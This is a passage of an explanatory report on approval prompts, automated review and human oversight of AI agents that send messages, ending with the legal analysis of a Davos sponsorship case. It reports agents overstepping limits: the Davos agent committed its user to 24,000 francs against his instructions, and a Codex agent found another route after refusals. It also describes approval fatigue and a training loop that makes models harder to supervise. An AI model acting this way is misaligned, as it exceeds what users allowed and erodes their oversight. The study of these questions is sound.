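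The same reasoning works for an outgoing email. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants it sent, *c* the loss if an unwanted email goes out, and *k* the cost of interrupting the user to ask. (In the earlier comparison of reports and gates, *c* was the share of errors a gate catches. That share is *d* here.) If the agent sends without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)·*c*. If it asks a user who always answers correctly, the loss is just *k*. The agent should therefore ask when

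*(1 − p)·c > k.*

Suppose an unwanted email is 100 times as bad as an interruption, so that *c* is 100 and *k* is 1. Asking is then worthwhile whenever 1 − *p* is above 0.01, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

Real users miss things. If the user catches only a share *d* of the unwanted emails, asking costs *k* and still lets through a loss of (1 − *p*)·(1 − *d*)·*c*. Subtracting this from the loss of sending without asking gives a new condition:

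*(1 − p)·d·c > k.*

| Share of unwanted emails the user catches (*d*) | Ask below this *p* if *c* = 100 | Ask below this *p* if *c* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 13.6% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 50% | 95% |
| 1% | Never | 90% |

The third row uses a measured value from an Anthropic study, in which paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous coding commands, compared with 89% for the automated check. The rate for emails may not be exactly the same. The second column of thresholds shows why a rule for payments or leases can reasonably ignore how sure the agent is. When the possible loss is large enough, asking for approval is worthwhile even if the user often fails to read the card.

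The formula compares only asking with sending, but the agent can also leave the email as a draft. Suppose *d* = 2%, *c* = 100, and the user is 60% likely to want the email. Sending without asking has an expected loss of 40, slightly less than the 40.2 for asking this inattentive user. If a wanted email is worth 10, leaving it as a draft has an expected loss of 10·*p*, or 6 in this case, so a draft is much the best choice. With these numbers, sending without asking is better than leaving a draft only when the agent is more than about 91% sure the user wants the email. An agent whose user approves everything should therefore send less, even though asking has become nearly useless.

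The draft option also limits how often an agent should ask an attentive user. If the benefit of the email is 10 and the harm of an interruption is 1, the agent should not ask when the user is less than 10% likely to want the email. LookOut similarly did nothing when a meeting seemed unlikely.

### Fewer cards, better read

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but how carefully a user reads a card probably depends on how many others they get that day. Suppose an agent writes 100 routine emails that are each 99.5% likely to be wanted, and ten doubtful ones that are each 80% likely. On average, 2.5 of the 110 are unwanted. If the agent asks about all of them and the tired user catches a fifth of the unwanted ones, two still go out. With the same losses per unwanted email and per interruption as before, the total loss is 200 from the emails plus 110 from the interruptions.

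If the agent asks only about the ten doubtful emails, the user might catch 60% of the bad ones. Then 0.8 unwanted doubtful emails and 0.5 unwanted routine ones go out, and the total loss falls from 310 to 140. The catch rates are invented, but the example shows why Anthropic might limit cards to "potentially sensitive" messages for the user's benefit as well as convenience.

A good automated check that runs before the card can make a routine card unnecessary, if it works as well on emails as it did on commands. If ten of 100 drafts are unwanted, and the check stops 89% of those and none of the others, about 91 drafts remain, of which 98.8% are wanted. That is just below the 99% threshold, so asking is barely worthwhile even with a perfectly attentive user, and not worthwhile with one who catches 13.6% of unwanted drafts.

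All of this depends on the estimate of *p*. If the agent is 99.5% sure when it should be 90% sure, it sends without asking and takes an expected loss of 10 to avoid an interruption that counts as a loss of 1. The agent's confidence is a poor guide if the model has misunderstood the task, since it may be just as confident about the wrong email. Anthropic admits that Duet can get a conversation wrong or misjudge how urgent something is. A fixed rule such as "ask before every message" wastes some of the user's time, but it doesn't require a good estimate and is easier for the user to check. Stanton would have known at once that an agent had broken such a rule. If the agent has to ask only "when it matters", the user can't tell whether it broke the rule or made a debatable judgement.

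The value of *c* is just as easy to get wrong. An agent that counts only its user's losses will treat a mistaken message to a stranger as doing little harm, even though the stranger may drive across town because of it.

### The Oversight Game

Horvitz's calculation assumes that the agent's goal is what is best for the user. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford University drop that assumption and study when an agent that pursues its own reward can safely decide for itself whether to ask first.

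In this model, at each step the agent chooses to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the agent acts, its action goes ahead. If it asks and the person trusts it, the action also goes ahead, much as when a user approves a card without reading it. The person can correct or stop the action only when the agent asks and the person is overseeing. This repeats over many steps, and the choices at each step affect the situation at the next.

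The main result holds when the game is a *Markov potential game*. In a single round, this means that the agent and the person share a common payoff, and the rest of each one's payoff depends only on what the other does. Suppose the agent gains Δ by switching from asking to acting. The part of its payoff that depends only on the person has not changed, so the common payoff must have risen by Δ. The person also gains this Δ, plus or minus the switch's effect on the part of their payoff that depends only on the agent.

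Overman and Bayati assume that this last part never falls when the agent asks less, because answering is a burden. The person then gains at least Δ. Under these two assumptions, the person is never worse off when the agent benefits from acting more independently. They also ran a simulation in which an agent moved around a grid with safety rules that its original training had not covered. The agent learned to ask when it was uncertain, the simulated person learned to oversee in the same places, and together they avoided breaking the rules.

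The theorem's hardest assumption to meet is that the agent and the user share a common payoff. Suppose training rewards an agent for finished tasks, while the user bears the whole loss from an unwanted email. If the agent sends without asking, it may gain a point while the user loses 100, so they have no common payoff and the theorem does not apply. GPT-6.1 Astra, which got better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within its user's limits, may have been closer to this case than to the one in the proof.

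The assumption about burden is more plausible but also incomplete, because a card shows the user what the agent is doing, which can be useful even when they approve the message. The café owner who reads the card for Elena learns that Duet attaches the data room to emails for investors, and can tell it to stop doing so before it writes to the next firm.

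## Three permission designs compared in an experiment

An agent can ask its user about every action, leave most decisions to an automated check, or follow rules the user wrote in advance. Muse, Duet and dots all mix these methods, so it is hard to tell from the products which one protects people best. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares the three methods, each tested on a separate group of people who do not work in software. The group that wrote its own rules stopped the smallest share of actions that went beyond the user's requests.

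### A scripted day

Yan recruited adults in the US through UserTesting, a company that pays people to try out software, and analysed the results of 113 of them. Each supervised the same simulated agent through one day, with a morning inbox, an airport trip and tidying up in the evening. The agent had no access to real accounts. A session took about 11 minutes.

The day contained 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, sending an RSVP to a dinner host and booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The agent proposed to call the airport, add travel insurance for $12, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these sounded helpful,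 such as reading the bank transactions, which was supposed to help with the trip budget.

The 34 participants in the first group allowed or denied every action. For the 44 in the second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The 35 participants in the third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran without the participant being asked.

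Yan counted overreach as blocked if either a participant denied it or a rule stopped it. Yan scored the 11 requested actions separately, because a design that stopped everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
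| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Nearly all the requested actions went ahead under each design. After statistical adjustment, written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more of each person's seven cases of overreach went ahead. The gap between written rules and automated review was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

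The assignment was not fully random either. Yan first assigned people to all three groups at random, then recruited more people for the written-rules group alone because it was small. Among the 94 people from the first round, the gap between the written-rules group and the group asked to approve every action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create it.

### The RSVP and the public post

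Two of the day's messages show how the designs differ. The user had asked the agent to send the RSVP but not to announce the trip publicly.

When participants approved every action, they were asked about both the RSVP and the post before either was sent. The screen described the post in plain language, and 7 of the 34 participants allowed it. Under automated review, the RSVP was sent without asking participants. They were asked only about the post, and 13 of 44 allowed it.

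Participants with written rules chose them before seeing either message. One rule covered everything the agent might send or publish, and 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask". The agent then asked them about both the RSVP and the post, and 15 of the 31 allowed the post. The other four had chosen "allow" or "never", so the post went out in at least 15 of 35 sessions (43%), compared with 21% when the agent asked for approval of every action.

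"Ask" was still a sensible choice. The same rule covered a message to a roommate and an invitation to a colleague, so "never" would have stopped three messages the user wanted, and "allow" would have published the post. Matt Robb's "allow always" also covered too much. A rule such as "write to people I name, but publish nothing" would have separated the messages the user wanted from the post, but participants could not write such a rule.

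It is harder to explain why most participants chose "ask" for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without interfering with the day's tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". They could not know what the agent would try later, and may have wanted to decide then. Because of these choices, 36 of the agent's 70 attempts to read private data in this group succeeded.

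### Why the written rules protected people least

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. With most of their rules, they therefore left the decision for later. Of the 148 cases of overreach that ran in this group, "allow" rules let through 15, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

That explains why the rules added little protection, but not why the group did worse than people who had no rules. It did worse because its members approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. If they had approved overreach at the same rate as the first group, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than the first group did.

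Selection cannot account for the overall gap. People who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so those who did see requests may have been more permissive, but the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Before the task, all participants had also answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. When Yan adjusted for those answers, the difference in approval rates between this group and the automated-review group fell only from 20.6 to 19.5 points, so the group being more permissive by chance probably explains little of the difference.

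Writing the rules may have changed how people read the requests. Someone who has asked to be consulted might see a request as proof that the system works, and feel less need to refuse. The experiment does not test this, which would take interviews or a different design. People's approvals also often contradicted their earlier answers. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a question about an action and later saw that action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

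Under automated review, the model referred all seven cases of overreach to the participant, so any that ran did so because the participant allowed them. A stricter version could have blocked all ten doubtful actions without asking. That would have stopped the overreach, but it would also have blocked three actions the user had requested, leaving the user without a ride to the airport. Anthropic's check for Claude Code does block actions by itself, so Yan's result doesn't measure how well such a check protects people. A perfect score on seven scripted actions also doesn't establish how often a model would miss real overreach.

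Having people approve every action protected them best, although they still let through two in five cases of overreach. It also took the most work, though not by much. Writing the four rules took about half a minute on average and saved about 45 seconds of answering requests. That saving would grow over weeks of use, since the user writes the rules only once.

A product that used written rules would also need software to recognise which actions fall under each rule. For the experiment, Yan assigned the categories by hand. In a separate test of 120 tools, a classifier read each tool's description and applied a "never" rule. It failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. An agent forbidden to send anything could therefore still send a message through a tool with a vague description.

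### What a simulated day leaves out

Approving overreach is not always a mistake. Yan labelled an action as overreach if the tasks did not require it, but some people might be glad of travel insurance for $12. In the first group, 88% allowed the call to the airport, which suggests that most saw it as good service. Without the call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the order of the designs stays the same. In the written-rules group, nearly half of those asked about the public post allowed it, and nearly three-quarters let the agent read their private messages. It seems very unlikely that so many of them saw these as welcome extras.

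The money and the messages were imaginary. With their own accounts, people might read more carefully, and they would know things that were not in the script, such as whether the dinner host dislikes late replies. But these participants had nothing to do for 11 minutes except supervise the agent, whereas a person with a real agent may get the same request while doing something else, such as queuing in a supermarket.

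The study cannot show what happens over months either. People might replace "ask" with narrower rules once they have seen what their agent tends to do, or they might stop reading what they approve. Yan suggests that software could help people move to narrower rules by detecting when a user always approves messages to one recipient and offering a rule for that recipient alone.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, even though one group blocked a third less overreach than another. People also want to be asked about messages. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. When the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor, trust fell to 3.10 out of 5, the lowest of any task, and the wish for approval beforehand reached 4.65. Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes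 but caused no such drop. Students regretted not getting a preview even when they rated the result a success, much as Katie Jacobs Stanton objected to an email she called innocuous. But Yan's participants had what these students wanted, a chance to refuse, and often did not use it.

### How software practitioners supervise their agents

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied people who use agents every day and have had time to develop habits. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. Most of the interviewees used coding agents such as Claude Code, which ask before they run commands or change files. The researchers then based a survey on the interviews. It received 115 responses, of which 107 answered the questions on permissions.

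Respondents could select several ways of overseeing an agent. The last column applies each one to an email in the user's name:

| Approach | Share of respondents | What it could do about an email |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% | Prevent it, if a limit covers sending |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works | 69.2% | Stop it, if the user steps in between the draft and the sending |
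| Review changes step by step | 30.8% | Stop it, if the agent waits for the review |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% | Allow an apology or a correction |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% | Nothing, until someone replies |

Practitioners move between these approaches. About 70% watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 32% relax once an agent has proved reliable. One interviewee with three hours to a deadline described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. That works tolerably well for code, because a test can reveal a fault before a customer finds it, but there is no equivalent test for an email.

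About 59% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, which is the first thing a personal agent requests. But a coding agent seldom needs an inbox, so these respondents lose little by refusing. They might answer differently about an assistant meant to handle their email.

Of the participants, 47.7% said they read individual requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third have become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests had started to look alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or a deadline, so a tool should not treat it as proof that the user wants the same thing approved in future.

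This conclusion relies on what people remember and admit, and Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and online forums, which may attract people with strong views about permissions. Yan's experiment provides a different kind of evidence for it. Within minutes, before fatigue could have had much effect, participants approved actions they had said an assistant should never take. An approval can therefore be a poor guide to what a person wants even when the person isn't tired. This is also a problem for Yan's proposal to turn repeated approvals into narrower rules. The user would have to confirm each new rule, but a tired user may accept that request without reading it too.

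Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. It may have found a permitted way to do the work, but he could not tell whether it still respected the limit he had in mind. If a user refuses to let an agent email a client, the agent could reasonably conclude that it should send a text instead, unless the user can also forbid all contact with the client.

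### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which cannot get tired, also approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Manual approval would have interrupted users for 720 of them. The reviewer denied seven of those 720, and only three led to a question for the user.

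Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. A plan describes work in terms the user understands, while a request may show a single command. The comparison is imperfect, since people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, users who approve nearly all individual requests evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

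Planting a request that people ought to refuse is a better test of their attention. In Anthropic's experiment, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and they caught 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the check the default, and the testers were working in an artificial project where a bad command could not hurt them. The low starting rate may therefore exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. But the testers had no personal stake at any point in the session, so this does not readily explain why they blocked fewer commands later.

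Many people avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. An email agent could make a similar mistake by asking "Allow Gmail to send message?" without showing the message. Because these are reports of problems, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval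 goes well.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that in a US government consultation, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. In late October, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its paid individual and team plans, so many users now get fewer approval requests without having chosen this.

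### Do agents wear down the people who supervise them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using an agent gradually takes away what a person needs to supervise it, which they consider a more basic problem than tiredness. The agent produces more than anyone can follow, so people rely on shortcuts such as trusting a confident summary. As the agent takes over the work, they get less practice at it and lose track of the details. They are then least able to step in when something unusual happens, which is when the agent most needs correcting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" among industrial operators in 1983.

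They add a step specific to AI. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals rewards smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version is then harder to supervise, and its users approve even more, whether or not any developer intended this.

There is fairly good evidence that attention declines. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, and a third of Salerno's respondents say they have become less careful. Yan's first group received the most requests and blocked the most overreach, so 18 requests were evidently too few to wear people down. But that group also let through 40% of the overreach within minutes of starting. Much of the weakness in supervision was therefore there from the beginning and cannot have developed through using the agent.

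Neither study measured skill. One of Salerno's respondents who relaxes after a run of good results may simply be directing attention to where it is most useful. With email, users are also more likely to lose track of what was said than to forget how to write. A user who has let an agent handle the correspondence with a landlord for three months may not remember that the landlord promised to repaint the kitchen. If the approval card shows only the latest reply, this user cannot tell from it that the correspondence has stopped mentioning the promise.

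The training loop is the most speculative part. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, and neither study followed a model through training. Yan's figures do suggest the kind of data such training would use. A developer who assumed that people want whatever they approve would conclude that 74% of the people in the written-rules group who saw the request wanted an agent to read their private messages.

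Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening, which supports the objection that people will adapt. Mitchell and colleagues reply that earlier tools such as search engines only returned results for people to judge, while agents act, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up.

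The objection has some force for coding, since a programmer can interrupt a long edit and undo it. But sending an email is a single step, so the user may have no chance to interrupt it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. Supervision that suits the other 99.2% could fail for irreversible actions such as sending email.

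A person also has to notice a mistake before stepping in. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed a fault when an automatic test failed, but they often missed faults that set off no warning, and were often confident that nothing was wrong. In earlier interviews, one person said that a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". A wrong promise in an email usually triggers no warning until the recipient acts on it.

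Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help but doubt they are enough. They also reject the idea that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because people want conflicting things from the same system. Several of their remedies assume an employer: rotating staff, enforcing breaks, and separating the person who approves the work from the person who benefits from it. These are hard to apply for someone who alone oversees an agent that answers the family's email.

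Other remedies suit a personal agent better. The agent could present related drafts together, so that the user reads a whole exchange with the landlord at once, and software could check the agent's summaries against the action log. The agent could also plant an error now and then, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The user might see a card for an invented email to the wrong Elena, and if they approved it, the harness would cancel it and tell them. Some people would find this insulting, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much. But users would learn how carefully they are reading, and in Yan's experiment their feeling of control was a poor guide to that.

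## The Davos sponsorship: who is bound by a message an agent sends

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to bed. By morning the agent had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, which he could not pay. Whether he owed the money depends on rules that lawyers developed for human assistants and much simpler programs.

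### What the agent agreed to

The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reprints a New York Times report on the case from March. The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation service from the startup Shortwave. It searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people Heyneman wanted to meet. A long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland ended in the sponsorship, against Heyneman's original instructions. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

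He did go to Davos. Hoffman (2026) interviewed him that week for *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail* because Swiss police had detained him over a home-made device he had left unattended in a hotel. He said he had paid €1,800 for a roundtable, which may be part of the €4,000, but the published interview contains nothing about a sponsorship.

The Times quotes nobody on the Swiss side and none of the texts, so its account of the deal seems to come from Heyneman alone. It doesn't identify the businessman or the body selling the sponsorship, or give the wording of the instructions. "Don't spend anything" and "ask me before you commit to anything" would both rule out the deal, but a vague request to keep costs down might not. No court appears to have considered the case, since the threat to exclude him settled it in practice.

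### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. A program is not a person, and the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts may still borrow the rules for human agents, because those rules cover assistants who promise more than they should.

*Actual authority* comes from what the principal tells or shows the agent. It covers whatever the agent can reasonably believe the principal wants, including the ordinary steps a task requires. An assistant told to find a speaking slot would have authority to write to organisers and accept a time, but not to agree to pay 24,000 francs if it had been told not to spend money. If Heyneman's instructions were as he describes, his agent had no actual authority for the sponsorship. Matt Robb's case is harder because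 a standing permission grants authority, and the dispute is over how far it extends.

Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, an unauthorised promise can still bind the principal if something the principal said or did led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The agent's own assurance is not enough. A company that gives someone the title "head of events" may have to honour a booking it had privately forbidden that person to make.

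Heyneman's position depends heavily on whether the businessman knew he was texting with a program, which the Times does not report. If he thought he was texting with Heyneman, the message looked like Heyneman's own acceptance. US contract law generally goes by how words reasonably appear to the other side, so Heyneman's private instructions would have helped him little. Disclosure can protect the user as well as the recipient. If the agent had introduced itself as an AI assistant, the businessman would have had more reason to ask whether it could commit a tiny startup to $31,000.

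### When silence becomes acceptance

A principal can also approve an unauthorised promise afterwards, which is called *ratification*. The law then treats the promise as authorised from the start. Ratification can be explicit or implied by conduct, but the principal normally has to know the important facts. Ratification covers the whole deal, so Heyneman could not have kept a sponsor's speaking slot while rejecting the price.

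Reading a report and saying nothing is not automatically ratification. Silence starts to count when a reasonable person would have objected, especially if the other side is visibly relying on the deal. Under US rules, Heyneman's possible responses would probably have had these effects:

| Response | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| He tells the businessman that morning that he never authorised the deal | No ratification, though the deal may bind him through apparent authority |
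| He says only that he can't pay | Unclear, because people also say this about debts they accept |
| He reads the agent's report and stays silent while the organisers print his logo | Probably ratification |
| He gives the speech as a sponsor | Almost certainly ratification, including the price |
| He never learns of the deal | Usually no ratification, though apparent authority may still bind him |

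The second row is closest to what he reportedly did. His later payment looks more like buying entry separately than accepting the sponsorship.

An after-the-fact report can thus change a user's legal position. A user who reads "Agreed to sponsor for 24,000 francs" has a reason to object promptly, but one who reads only "Followed up with the organisers" has learned too little to approve anything. It is less clear what a user knows after skimming a digest in which the sponsorship is item nine of twelve, though a court might infer that someone who opened the digest read all of it. Users who refuse to look are not safe either, because a principal who knows that facts are missing and approves anyway can still ratify. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond without asking, would find it hard to plead ignorance.

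A user's silence can also widen an agent's authority to send later messages. If an agent orders lunch from the same caterer three times without permission, and the user notices and pays each time, the caterer can reasonably assume that a fourth lunch order is authorized, but not an order for a 200-guest wedding. To prevent this, the user has to tell both the agent and the caterer that the agent may not order without permission. Katie Jacobs Stanton told Instinct that it had broken her trust, but a complaint to the agent does not change what a recipient believes.

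Objecting quickly helps even if the promise is binding. The other side generally cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, and an organiser who learns of the objection the next morning may be able to sell the sponsorship to someone else.

### What US law says about electronic agents

The main US statute on such contracts is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Today's AI agents fit that definition. The official comments address the possibility of programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts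 free to interpret the term accordingly.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, as may have happened between Heyneman's agent and the businessman. West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* uses the same wording. Where this law applies, a user can't escape a contract just by proving that they were asleep. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

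But section 14 provides only that a contract *may* form this way. Section 9 attributes an electronic agent's message to the person using the agent, but the message's legal effect depends on the circumstances and other law. The example in the comments is a computer that orders goods when stock falls within parameters its owner has set. Heyneman's agent went against its instructions, so the example doesn't settle his case.

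The businessman could point out that the comments make people responsible for the results of the tools they use. Heyneman could answer that the commissioners expressly assumed a tool that acts only within its preset programming. The businessman has the better argument if he had no reason to doubt the acceptance, because he could not see Heyneman's instructions and Heyneman chose the tool. His argument would be weaker if the agent had behaved oddly in the conversation.

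The Act is also limited to business, commercial and governmental dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. It does not apply when an agent accepts a dinner invitation for its user.

### When the user's own agent makes the error

Section 10 helps people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose the businessman had meant to ask Heyneman's agent for 24,000 francs but typed 2,400. If the agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, he could undo the deal, provided he notified Heyneman promptly, returned anything he had received and had not benefited from it. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* contains the same rule.

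Heyneman could not use this rule, because his own agent made the error. The comments call that a "system error". Unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it, only their contract and the general law of mistake apply.

Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* is more generous to users, suggesting that they may be able to void purchases made by their agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That rule fits a customer who makes a mistake while ordering from a shop's automated system. It is doubtful that it applies when the customer's own agent makes the mistake, so users would be unwise to rely on it. The rule also assumes that each of the two sides uses its own tools, but a commercial agent usually belongs to a third company, and the user only partly controls its software.

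Under the general law of mistake in the US, a party can undo a contract over its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for that party, and was not a risk that party had taken on. In addition, either enforcing the deal must be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Heyneman could argue that the businessman should have been suspicious, and the businessman could reply that anyone who lets a program negotiate overnight accepts the risk of a mistake.

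It is also hard to say whose mistake it was, because Heyneman was asleep and had no belief about the sponsorship. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in 2020 in Quoine v B2C2, where programs had traded cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price. The judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This made sense for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but nobody had programmed the sponsorship deal into Heyneman's agent.

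Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, draws a simpler rule from a Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a discount after booking, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Vonk concludes that anything a company's agent says counts as a statement by the company. This rule works well when a company informs customers on its own website, where they have little reason to check what they are told. But the customer wanted compensation for wrong information, so the decision does not establish that every promise by a private person's agent is binding.

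### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's obligations depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For an agent that sends messages, the ability to reverse an output would be the hardest to provide.

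A personal agent that handles ordinary correspondence would not normally count as high-risk, because that category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. But the same software can become high-risk if it is used for one of those purposes. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants and drafts rejection emails as high-risk. A café owner who used a general assistant this way could also take on the provider's obligations, because the Act can treat someone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use as its provider.

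Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products. Amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Most users of personal agents would not get Article 14's protection on any of these dates, so the delay makes little difference to them.

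### Telling recipients that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. According to Vonk, the requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, and breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Users know that Muse or a dot is an AI, so the uncertainty is about recipients. An agent that negotiates by text with a stranger for hours seems to interact directly with that person. A single email that the user reads and approves before it goes out is closer to the user's own message, written with help. An agent that answers one routine email under a standing permission falls somewhere in between. Nannini and colleagues list Article 50 among the rules for sales agents that write personalised messages and schedule meetings, much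 as Heyneman's agent did. They also report that the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents as of early 2026.

Article 50 might not have helped the businessman, because Switzerland is outside the EU. It also doesn't require an agent to state what it has authority to promise. A line such as "I'm an AI assistant, and nothing is final until Sebastian confirms it" would have told the businessman that he was dealing with an AI and that it couldn't finalize a deal. It would also have made it very hard to claim that a contract existed.

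### The overseer who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person shields the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

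Personal agents can put users in the same position. Heyneman faced the bill for a negotiation his agent conducted while he slept. An approval step would have given him a real chance to refuse, but approval steps can also shift blame to a user who misses one bad request among a hundred. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed the dangerous command, so a tap on "approve" is weak evidence that someone knowingly accepted a risk. A stop button also helps the company's defence more than it helps the user if the message goes out before the user hears of it.

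It would still be unfair to leave the loss with the recipient, who did not choose the agent and may have turned down another sponsor. It might be better to hold the user to the promise but let the user recover some of the cost from the company if its design made the mistake likely. Andrew Lee, Shortwave's chief executive, told the Times that a bot could draft any number of emails, "but you prevent it from actually sending an email without checking with you first." If users have to set up that protection themselves, they must guard against a danger that the company understands better than they do.

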